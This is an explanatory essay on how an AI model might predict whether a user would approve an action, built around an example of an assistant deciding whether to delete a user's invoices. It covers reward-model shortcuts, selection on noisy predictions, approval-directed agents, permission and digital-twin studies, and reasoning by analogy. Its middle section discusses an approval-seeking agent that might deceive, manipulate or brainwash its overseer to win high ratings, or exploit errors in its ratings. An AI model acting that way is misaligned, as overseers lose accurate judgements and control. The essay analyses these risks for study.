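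The tests can contain such clues too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a standard collection of comparisons, for surface features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest features did not involve particular words, and length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label with 100% precision. A model could therefore do well on these comparisons by relying on form.

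Researchers can reduce a model's reliance on a known shortcut. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a model to separate the features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't. On mathematics problems, the model's average score hardly varied with the length of the answer. But as *DynaCF* (2026) points out, many methods depend on someone naming the shortcut in advance. If the newsletters in Mara's log all came from outside her company and the lease didn't, an assistant could learn to approve deletions by sender, a shortcut that no list of common ones would include.

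### Choosing the option with the highest prediction

A predictor that is accurate on average overestimates approval for the options a system uses it to choose. Suppose the true approval of each option, T, and the prediction error, E, are independent standard normal variables (average 0, standard deviation 1), and the prediction is P = T + E. For an option picked at random, the error averages zero.

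Suppose the assistant compares 100 options and takes the one with the highest prediction. The largest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51, and P has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest prediction averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Because T and E have the same variance, each accounts on average for half of any given prediction. The chosen option's true approval therefore averages about 1.8, and the rest of its prediction is error.

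| Options compared | Winner's average prediction | Winner's average true approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Choosing the option with the highest predicted approval still helps here, since a random option would average 0, but trusting that option's predicted score is risky. If Mara accepts only actions whose true approval is above 2, an option with a prediction of 3.5 meets that threshold only about 36% of the time.

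With heavier-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are less rare, searching through more options can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Half of the errors are still smaller than 1, but the highest prediction among 100 options is typically around 46, and the true approval of the option with that prediction averages only about 0.06. With 10,000 options, it averages less than 0.001. A very high prediction usually requires both a good option and a favourable error when errors are normal, but with Cauchy errors it is far more likely to come from one enormous error, so it gives almost no information about how good the option is.

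Real errors fit neither distribution exactly. If an assistant drafts 100 plans for Mara's inbox, one might include the step "retire the old invoices", which means deleting them. A predictor that doesn't recognize this as deletion could make a heavy-tailed error. The more plans the assistant drafts, the more likely one is to contain such wording, and the predictor then ranks that plan near the top.

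Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves a similar selection, because it trains a language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting one known shortcut can have side effects. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with and without a penalty for long responses. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. But the model also stated its answers with more confidence (0.84 instead of 0.80), and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

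They argue that reward models score confident answers higher and that hedging takes up words, so the length penalty pushed the model towards confident answers instead of long ones. The experiment used one small model, and shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact. Still, the penalty would have looked successful in a test that checked only length.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test cases can always distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward for every case. This is because the trained system produces different outputs from those in the test. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to tell whether the bias had been corrected or shifted. They recommend examining what a system produces after optimisation, and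 tracking length, confidence and flattery together.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed deliberately building agents that choose this way. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent with the goal of an empty inbox would judge a plan by whether it emptied the inbox, while an approval-directed agent would predict what Mara would think of the action, including the means.

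One argument for this design is that nobody has to specify a complete goal in advance, because the agent can estimate the overseer's view of an unforeseen situation when it arises. Mistakes may also do less damage. If Mara rates actions carelessly, she gets a careless assistant, whereas an agent with a wrong goal might resist her attempts to correct it. An unsure assistant can also ask Mara, since she would often rate asking highly.

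The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the assistant is 97% sure that nobody needs the invoices. Mara would rate deletion 1 if nobody needs them and −50 if the accountant does, and she would rate archiving 0.9 either way. Deletion is probably the better action, but its expected rating is −0.53. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons could get this wrong, because the comparisons record how often people prefer an action, which can differ greatly from how much they would lose by it. If people with all the facts preferred deletion in 97% of cases that look the same to the model, the Bradley-Terry formula would score deletion about 3.5 points above archiving.

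An agent seeking high ratings might deceive or manipulate the person who gives them. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, explains Abram Demski's 2018 answer, which is that the agent should judge each plan by what the overseer thinks of it before it has affected her. A plan to brainwash the overseer into approving everything would earn high ratings later, but she would reject it now.

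Byrnes finds a parallel in human pride. People who admire an honest friend and want to be like him usually won't lie to win his approval, because they imagine how he would react to the plan. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way. He doesn't claim to know how to build an AI system that does, and he rejects the algorithms that Christiano developed for the purpose.

Two difficulties remain in Demski's account. A person can't inspect the millions of plans an agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned substitute for her, which can be wrong. The substitute may also be unable to judge ideas that the person wouldn't understand, which would limit what the agent can do. Mara's records add a third difficulty, because Christiano's proposal calls for her considered judgement and most entries in a permission log are quick clicks.

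The selection effect makes the first difficulty worse, because the agent chooses the plans that its substitute for Mara rates highest. Christiano replies in *In defense of maximization* that he has no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval is especially problematic, and that safety mechanisms seem plausibly sufficient. He would still feel more comfortable with systems that don't use their ingenuity to exploit users. One way to build such systems is to let approval guide the search for plans as well, so that the agent doesn't look for mistakes in the ratings. This should remove some of the worst cases, but it can't remove the effect entirely. In the calculation with 100 options, half of the winner's score came from error even though nobody was looking for mistakes.

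A commenter on Byrnes's post asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes answered that he was studying how such motivation works and had no plan for using it. Mara's reactions to what the assistant actually does could provide part of the correction. But she can object to a deletion only if she notices it, and her objection might come too late if the assistant has deleted the only copies of the invoices.

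## How well past decisions predict one person's next decision

Mara might object too late to save the invoices, so the assistant has to predict her reaction correctly before it acts. Researchers have measured how often such predictions are right for individual people, in tasks ranging from sharing data with software to answering survey questions.

### Sharing data with AI agents

The test closest to Mara's situation comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, which asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants saw queries, such as a request for last year's tax filing details, and decided whether a tool could have each piece of data involved. The queries covered eight domains, from entertainment to finance.

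The researchers then predicted answers they had held back. They treated only "always share" and "never share" as true answers, and kept the 181 people who gave such answers on at least five queries. This left 7,563 decisions (5,244 grants and 2,319 refusals).

The first predictor was a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, prompted with the person's past decisions, age range, education, sex, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The second used collaborative filtering, the method online shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought. The third gave the language model the second predictor's most confident suggestions as extra examples.

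Collaborative filtering compares people instead of cases. Suppose two other users, Priya and Tom, have answered all five of Mara's requests and the invoice request. Priya gave the same five answers as Mara and refused the invoice deletion. Tom approves everything, so he agrees with Mara on three requests out of five. If each person's vote counts in proportion to their agreement with Mara, her predicted approval is 0.6 / (1 + 0.6), or about 0.38. The researchers' software does something similar. It gives each user and each request a vector, repeatedly averages the vectors of users and requests that past decisions connect, and scores a new pairing of user and request by multiplying their vectors.

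This method doesn't require anyone to describe the cases, so nobody has to choose features. But it does require other people to have decided the same request. A researcher can ask hundreds of people whether they would give a passport number to a travel tool, but can't collect other people's decisions about Mara's request in the same way, because only she has these invoices and this accountant.

| Predictor | Accuracy on all decisions | Refusals predicted as grants | Accuracy on its most confident predictions | Coverage of those predictions |
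|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "allow" | 69.3% | 100% | | |
| Similar users | 83.3% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Language model with own history | 84.4% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.2% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The combined predictor was the most accurate overall, but it beat the language model alone by only 0.7 points. When each predictor was limited to its most confident cases, the one based only on similar users did best. That predictor's reported accuracy may be slightly too high. The researchers set the cut-off between "allow" and "deny" where the two kinds of error are equally common, and both error rates in the test were exactly 16.7%, which suggests that they used the test answers to choose the cut-off.

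The combined predictor wrongly predicted a grant for 15.2% of refusals, or about 350 decisions. These errors made up about one in 14 of its predicted grants. In each case, the assistant would have shared data that the person never wanted to share.

### How much the history adds

The researchers also varied how much of each person's history the combined predictor received.

| Past queries available | Accuracy | Refusals predicted as grants |
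|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | About 82% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | About 84% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The two rounded accuracies are calculated from the error rates. With no history, the predictor was less accurate than a program that always answers "allow", which would score 69.3%. But the predictor caught about 69% of refusals, while that program would miss every one, so a less accurate predictor can still protect people better when most answers are yes.

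The first few queries produced more than half of the improvement. From them, the model may have learned mainly how permissive the person was in general. A simple way to check would be to compare the model with a baseline that always predicts the person's most common answer, either overall or in that domain. The researchers don't report this comparison, and the model might not do much better than the baseline. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart-home requests, compared with 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel.

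Counting only firm answers also made prediction easier. When the assistant requested data it needed for its task, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7% on average. They therefore asked the assistant to check again next time in more than half of cases, which the test left out. The 85.1% applies only to decisions that people were ready to hand over. In the other cases, people had asked to be consulted, so even a correct guess of yes or no would go against their request.

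A correct prediction can also repeat a person's mistake. In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers had the agent request some data it didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on these answers also learns to share unnecessary data.

### From one domain to another

Accuracy varied widely between people. It was above 90% for 35.4% of users and perfect for 12.7%, but only 49.0% for one user, about the same as a coin toss. This user generally shared data for smart-home, travel and health requests and refused for social, finance and shopping ones. The researchers suggest that when the history contained more requests from the first group, the model predicted approval in the second group too, and when it contained more from the second, the model predicted refusal in the first.

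For many people, carrying expectations from one domain to another does little harm. Nearly half of the participants (46.3%) allowed similar shares of requests in every domain, with a standard deviation below 0.1. Some users whose decisions varied more between domains were also predicted well. A standard deviation of 0.27 or more occurred among 13.9% of the best-predicted fifth of users, compared with 22.2% of the worst-predicted fifth. The best-predicted users also had longer histories, averaging 11.7 past queries against 9.4, so the model had more chances to learn where their answers changed.

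The researchers divided each person's queries into five parts and predicted each part from the other four, so the model could often predict a finance decision from other finance decisions. The test therefore doesn't measure transfer to a new domain. An assistant that had only handled Mara's entertainment requests could do considerably worse than the overall figure when predicting her decisions about her bank details.

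The predictor was right every time about fitness goals but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. It predicted refusal in 87.5% of the payment cases that people had allowed, apparently because it relied too much on payment details being sensitive. People who usually guard their card number may still want a shop to have it when they are buying something there. Participants also disagreed most about payment details, so similar users' decisions were less helpful for prediction.

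Disagreement and inconsistency don't explain every weak result, although the researchers attribute low accuracy in some domains to varied preferences. Accuracy was lowest for smart-home requests (80.1%), where they found individuals to be among the most consistent.

### Earlier predictions on phones

When an app asks to use a resource such as the camera, phones have long applied the owner's first answer to later requests. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues studied 131 people and trained a classifier to detect when the context had changed since an earlier decision. It correctly predicted 96.8% of their decisions, making about a quarter as many errors as the existing system.

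Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016), in *Follow My Recommendations*, relied on the preferences of similar people instead. Their assistant asked each user a few questions, matched them to a group with similar preferences, and recommended settings. In a trial with 72 people on their own phones, participants adopted 78.7% of the recommendations and later changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted. These figures measure acceptance more than accuracy, since people may follow a recommendation they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

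The phone results look better than 85.1%, but the task is easier on phones because they have a short, fixed list of resources and the same apps repeatedly request them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* notes that earlier predictors handled only known types of data (15 in some notable work on voice assistants) and needed retraining to cover new ones. Its own queries involved 142 types. A language model can at least attempt a prediction for a type that is absent from a person's history, because it can read the type's description.

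### Simulated individuals

An assistant might have few relevant permissions on record but know a lot else about a person. Researchers test how well such knowledge predicts a person's answers by building digital twins. They give a language model a long description of a real person, have it answer new questions as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed surveys and played games for money, and did both again two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers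 removed questions that substantially overlapped with the interview and withheld from the model each person's answers to the test questions.

The table compares each method with the participants' own retest agreement of 79.5% in two ways. The first divides the method's accuracy by 79.5%. The second takes the gap between 79.5% and the accuracy of always predicting the sample's most common answer, and gives the share of that gap that the method covers.

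| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

The first comparison is the usual way to report such results, but it makes them look better than they are. A program given no information about the person already scores 75% on that scale, so a simulation that is "92% as accurate as the person" is less complete than it sounds. By the second measure, the interview and survey together supplied about two-thirds of the individual information that the retest showed was available. Even this overstates the result, because the highest possible accuracy can exceed retest agreement.

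Using age, sex, race and similar facts was almost no more accurate than predicting the most common answer. The interviews helped much more, partly because they sometimes contained the answer. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Removing 80% of the interview transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

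The interview and survey did not help predict choices in the games, in which participants decided how much money to keep, share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interview and survey missed by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographics and 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions, so there was room for better predictions. The simulations tended to choose what would earn the most money, which real participants did less often. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. For Mara's assistant, a long conversation about her attitude to record-keeping might therefore be less useful than a few decisions about actual files.

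### Questions further from the record

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on questions less like those in the record. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other matters. In the dataset's first test, twins built from these answers were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the participants' own retest accuracy. But that test didn't compare the twins with simpler predictions, such as those based on demographics.

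The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They measured accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the answer scale and subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

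| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding the 500 answers to the demographics made no significant difference to the model's accuracy, but it did raise the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of two people who answer 2 and 4. A model with only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model with their full records might predict 3 and 5. Both models are wrong by one point for each person, but the second ranks the two people correctly. A correct ranking helps to find the customers most likely to object to something, but is much less useful to an assistant that has to decide whether one particular customer would object.

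The twins predicted poorly with every model the researchers tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. The twins also tended to accept algorithmic hiring more readily than the people they represented and to find online targeting less intrusive. A permission assistant with the same tendency would share too much data.

These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, probably in large part because the new questions were less similar to the record used to predict them. Park's simulations predicted survey attitudes from interviews about the same person's life and society, and from answers to the same survey. The record didn't improve their predictions in the money games either, which were less like it. But the two projects also used different models and measures. Park's 72.8% counts exact matches, while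 Peng's 0.748 gives partial credit for near misses, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Peng's group also found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, but more recent results soften this criticism. In the current version of Park's research, adding the interview and survey reduced these gaps to 2.6 and 2.7 percentage points, slightly smaller than the income and education gaps in how consistently people repeated their own answers.

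### Predicting a group and predicting a person

A method can predict a group's approval rate correctly while being wrong about many of its members. Suppose 70 of Mara's 100 customers would let her share their address with a courier. Predicting "yes" for everyone is correct for 70 customers but puts the approval rate at 100%. Predicting "yes" for 70 customers picked at random, and "no" for the rest, gives the correct approval rate but is correct for only 58 customers on average (49 who approve and 9 who don't). Choosing the most likely answer for each person makes the group look more uniform than it is.

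Digital twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues tested. Schröder and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found several reports that language models miss the diversity of human answers even where they reproduce the average. Better records also help preserve this variation. In Park's data, the spread of simulated survey answers was 70% of the real spread when the simulation used demographics alone and 87% when it used the interview and survey.

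Even the averages in Peng's studies were only roughly right. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations. A business that wanted to know how its customers felt about a new policy would get about the same precision by surveying eight to ten of them.

Mara's assistant therefore can't rely on high agreement with average judgements to predict what she will approve. GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.95 with people's average moral ratings would stay the same if Mara disagreed with the average every time. For her invoices, the assistant needs evidence from her own decisions, or from people who have decided the same kind of request the way she does.

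### Deciding for patients who cannot

Relatives of seriously ill patients have to predict the patient's decisions when the patient can no longer make them. Under a standard called substituted judgement, the relative, or surrogate, should choose the treatment the patient would have chosen, even if the relative would prefer another.

*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients who could still decide said what they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when patients had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

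Knowing someone for decades therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. But the 68% should be compared with the same kind of baseline as the permission results. If two-thirds of patients wanted a treatment, a surrogate who always said yes would do about as well. The patients' answers were also hypothetical and might have changed on another day, so some of the errors may not have been the surrogates' fault.

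Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a patient preference predictor to help surrogates choose treatment for patients who cannot decide for themselves. It would use surveys of what large numbers of people want in such situations to predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age and sex. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writings and past treatment decisions.

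Park's results suggest why the personal material could matter, since predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Peng's results suggest a limit, because hundreds of a person's answers on other subjects did little to help predict their response to a new one. Neither project asked about life-sustaining treatment, so the results are reasons for caution but don't measure how well a medical predictor would perform. A patient's earlier decisions about treatment would probably help predict her next one more than a large archive of her e-mails would.

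Some philosophers object that even a correct prediction is not the patient's choice. On this view, respecting someone's autonomy means letting her decide for her own reasons. A predictor might use the fact that most women her age refuse a ventilator to predict correctly that she would too, when her own reason is a religious belief or something she saw happen to her father. The decision matches her wishes, but nobody has considered what mattered to her.

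Defenders reply that an incapacitated patient can't choose for herself. A relative's guess isn't her choice either, and it may be less accurate. Treating her as she would have wanted is still a way of respecting her, and a better prediction makes that treatment more likely. She could also have agreed in advance to let doctors use a predictor, in which case relying on it would follow her own decision.

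This is a good answer to anyone who would accept a relative's guess but reject a more accurate one from software. It is less convincing where patients care about who decides. A patient may want her husband to decide even if he is more likely than the software to get it wrong, because she trusts him or he will have to live with the outcome. He could still use the software's prediction when making the decision.

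The defence also depends on the patient being unable to answer. Because Mara can answer, it does not justify her assistant deleting the invoices based on a prediction.

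## The conditions under which an analogy is sound

Accuracy figures measure how often past decisions have predicted later ones, but not when a given precedent justifies a prediction. Mara refused to throw out the lease, which seems a good reason to expect that she would refuse to delete the invoices. She also approved deleting the newsletters, but that seems a poor reason to expect that she would approve deleting the invoices. An account of sound analogies should explain this difference without assuming the answer.

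### Why shared features aren't enough

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, start with the basic form of the argument: one case has features P and Q, another case also has P, so the second case has Q. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose two cars are 1982 Mustang hatchbacks with the same trim and engine. If one is worth $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, that is no reason to think the other is red. Both arguments have the same form and start from the same shared features, so neither the form nor the amount of similarity explains why only one is convincing.

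Someone who has examined one robin closely can expect other robins to have legs longer than their beaks, but not to have the same scratch on the beak. Counting examples doesn't explain the difference, because she has seen one example of each feature and no counterexample to either. She needs background knowledge about which features members of a species share.

Davies and Russell set two requirements for this background knowledge. It must make the conclusion follow from the premises, but the conclusion must not follow without the earlier case. The general statement "Mara refuses to destroy any only copy that someone relies on" would justify the prediction about the invoices. But it fails the second requirement, because the assistant could predict her refusal without looking at the lease.

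### The determination rule

Their solution is a statement that some features fix an outcome, without specifying which outcome. When P and Q are yes-or-no features, the rule is

(∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) or (∀x: P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x)).

This means that either everything with P has Q or nothing with P does, so a single case with P shows which is true. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies, 1988) gives the example of assuming that either all cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pay a toll or none do. A driver who assumes this can find out whether there is a toll by watching one car.

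For features with more than two values, the rule becomes

∀x, y: F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y).

Cases with the same F must have the same G. For the two Mustangs, F is the make, model, design, engine, condition and year, and G is the price. These features don't determine a car's colour, so the argument about the red car fails.

Let F be whether an action would destroy the only copy of a document and whether someone relies on that document, and let G be Mara's decision. Suppose F determines G. The lease has the values (yes, yes), and she refused. The invoices have the same values, so she would refuse again. This follows from the lease alone, and fifty newsletter approvals would make no difference because their values are (no, no). If there were copies of the invoices on the shared drive, their values would be (no, yes). No record has those values, so the rule would give no prediction.

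A weighted vote works well only if Mara's judgements change little between similar cases. A determination rule works even if changing one feature in F completely changes her answer, but it requires that the cases match exactly on F and that nothing outside F affects her answer. If a legal duty to delete seven-year-old invoices would change her answer, then F doesn't determine it, and we can't infer her answer from the lease until F includes that duty.

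A determination rule also simplifies the search for precedents. Davies and Russell describe a program that has to find Jack's native language, given the rule that nationality determines native language. Jack is British, and so is Jill, though Giuseppe, an Italian, is more like Jack in sex and height. The program looks for someone with Jack's nationality, finds Jill and answers "English", without measuring overall similarity. Mara's assistant could similarly search only for copies that someone relies on and find the lease among thousands of newsletters, provided that its log shows which copies those are.

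People often know which factors matter to a decision before they can state a complete rule, so Davies and Russell suggest asking experts for those factors. Mara could tell her assistant that copies and other people's needs matter without deciding in advance what to do for every combination of the two.

### Partial determination

Even nationality has exceptions, since people from Switzerland, India or Canada may have different native languages. Davies therefore defines a graded version of determination called uniformity. For each value of F, it takes the probability that two cases with that value also have the same G, then averages these probabilities:

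U(G | F) = (1/p) Σ wᵢ · Pr[G(x) = G(y) | F(x) = F(y) = Pᵢ].

Here P₁ to Pₚ are the values of F seen so far, and the weights wᵢ can be larger for values with better samples. According to Davies, Stuart Russell's "partial determination" is the same measure with every weight equal to 1.

The average treats each value of F separately so that one common kind of case doesn't dominate. Suppose Mara's log contains ten requests each about newsletters, duplicate photos and meeting agendas, and she approved them all. It also contains 70 about client files, and she approved half of those.

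| Question about Mara's log (invented) | Probability that two decisions agree |
|---|---|
| Two requests about client files | 49% |
| Any two requests of the same kind, drawn at random | 52% |
| Average over the four kinds, equally weighted | 87% |

If Mara decides one request of an unfamiliar kind, the 87% figure is the better estimate of the chance that she will decide the next one the same way, though it is rough because it comes from only four kinds. For another client file, the assistant should use the 49% figure, which means that one precedent predicts her decision no better than chance.

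F may only partly determine Mara's approval, either because it omits a relevant feature or because she is inconsistent. The assistant could separate these causes by asking her some questions twice. If F contains everything that matters, her answers to two different cases with the same F should agree as often as her two answers to the same question. If they agree less often, the difference between the two rates is twice the variance in her probability of approval among cases with the same F. For example, if repeated answers agree 90% of the time but matching cases agree only 70% of the time, the variance is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 32 percentage points, so F must be missing something important. If both rates are 90%, the remaining disagreement is noise, and adding features to F wouldn't reduce it.

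### Testing a claimed determination

Two cases with the same F but different decisions refute a strict determination rule. Mara's newsletters and photos both have the values (no, no), and she approved both deletions, so they support the rule. They are the only test in her disposal records, because no other record has the same values as the lease. If she had approved deleting the only copies of contracts that a client relied on, the rule would not describe her decisions correctly, though she might still say that this approval was a mistake.

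A long list of features can pass a check against past judgements simply because few cases match on all of them. Fifty records make 1,225 pairs. If the records are spread evenly across the possible combinations of features, about 306 pairs match on two yes-or-no features, but only about one matches on ten. A rule with ten features would therefore probably pass because there are almost no pairs to test it on.

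A list of features can determine an outcome even if some of the features are irrelevant. Davies gives the absurd example that the colour of someone's shirt determines how many steps the Statue of Liberty has, because the number of steps never changes. He therefore defines a feature as relevant if some list determines the outcome with it but not without it. A designer should look for the shortest list that passes the tests, since every unnecessary feature makes it harder to find a matching precedent.

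Mara's decisions on requests that share the features must also agree more often than her decisions do overall. If she approves 90% of all requests, two of her decisions chosen at random will agree 82% of the time, so a set of features with 83% uniformity would barely help predict her decision. Davies counts F as statistically irrelevant when its uniformity equals this overall rate of agreement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy objects that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. In its example, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed in 1934 that meperidine made mice curl their tails into an S shape. Researchers had seen this only with morphine, so he guessed that meperidine might also have morphine's narcotic effects. Later tests showed it was an effective painkiller. Schaumann had no list of features that determine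 a drug's effects, and one purpose of animal testing is to discover effects that no theory predicts.

This objection is weaker for approvals, because Mara can name factors that matter to her and her later decisions can contradict what she said. It still has some force, because she may not think of a factor until a case raises it. A determination rule sets a clear standard for proof, but few everyday precedents will fully meet it.

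### A known connection and no critical difference

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions that don't require a complete list of relevant features. The two cases must share observable properties. In the source case, those properties must be causally connected to the property that the argument transfers. The new case must not have been shown to lack the source case's essential properties or causal relations.

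The encyclopedia entry argues that the causal requirement is too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning, as they did electricity. He knew of no causal connection between those properties and attraction to points, but the properties were strongly correlated with it.

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, allows other kinds of connection, including mathematical proofs. He argues that a good analogy states a clear relationship that can be generalised. The encyclopedia entry sets out his two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the inferred one in the source case, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. The second condition fails if there is any known critical difference between the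 cases.

Three British court decisions show why a sound analogy depends more on the reasons for a judgement than on how alike the objects are. In 1932, the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable after a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer made a consumer ill. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness might cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the drink beforehand. A later court extended this principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But a court did not apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift looks more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, but the lift case shared the features that made the ginger beer manufacturer liable.

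Similarly, the lease supports a prediction about Mara's invoices only if her reason for keeping the lease, such as that someone relies on it, could also apply to the invoices.

Some similarities weaken an analogy. In 1993, McKay used microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes to argue that simple life was possible on Mars. Cold makes life less likely, so the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is a better candidate than Mars today, even though it resembled Antarctica less. Likewise, the lease and the invoices are both old, but age is a reason to get rid of something. Newer invoices would resemble the lease less, but Mara would have more reason to refuse.

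*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that such criteria depend on ambiguous terms like "essential" and "critical". Determination gives these terms a more definite meaning, since a difference is critical if it concerns a feature needed to determine the outcome. But someone who doesn't yet know which features are needed still has to use judgement. Easwaran points out in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning* that people typically use analogies in subjects they don't understand well enough for more definite arguments.

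The encyclopedia entry explains that Bartha's defence of analogy supports only the conclusion that a hypothesis is plausible enough to investigate. That is enough for Mara's assistant to treat a refusal as a serious possibility and leave the invoices alone for now, but deleting them would require more than a plausible case that she would approve.

### From one population to another

An assistant that uses other people's decisions as precedents needs to know whether findings about those people apply to a new group. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a formal theory of this problem, which they call transportability. In one of their examples, researchers want to apply the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where the population has a different mix of ages. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can estimate the overall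 effect in New York by weighting the result for each age by that age's share of New York's population.

The same calculation works for approval rates. If z is the relevant feature, P describes the original population and P* describes the new one, then

P*(approve) = Σ P(approve | z) · P*(z),

provided that people in both populations approve equally often when z is the same. Suppose freelancers approve 90% of deletions when another copy exists and 20% when none does. Copies exist for 80% of their requests, so they approve 76% overall. At an accounting firm where copies exist for only 30% of requests, the predicted approval rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%.

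If the law requires the firm to keep its originals, its staff may refuse deletions even when copies exist. The 90% then doesn't apply to the firm, and changing the weights can't correct the prediction, so the assistant needs decisions from the firm itself. A difference that doesn't affect approval, such as the length of file names, needs no correction.

A trained model can face the same two problems under distribution shift. The mix of cases may change while people's standards stay the same, or people may judge the same cases differently. Reweighting can correct an overall approval rate for the first change, but only if the original data include every relevant kind of case.

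### Whether an analogy is only an unstated rule

Legal philosophers disagree about whether reasoning by analogy is a distinct form of reasoning. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that it isn't. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a judge needs some way to decide which similarities matter. If she has a rule for this, she can apply it to the new case without the precedent. If she has no rule, she is relying on intuition or deciding the new case on its merits, and the precedent again gives no support for her decision.

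Determination rules offer another possibility. Alexander and Sherwin are right that a sound analogy needs a general premise, but the premise doesn't have to contain the answer. The assistant might know that Mara's decision depends only on whether other copies of a document exist and whether anyone relies on it, without knowing how she decides. It could learn this from her decision about the lease. It would then have a rule, that she refuses to destroy the only copy of a document that someone relies on, but it couldn't have reached that rule without the precedent. Davies accepts that a sound analogy implies a rule, because he treats it as equivalent to a sound generalisation from one example.

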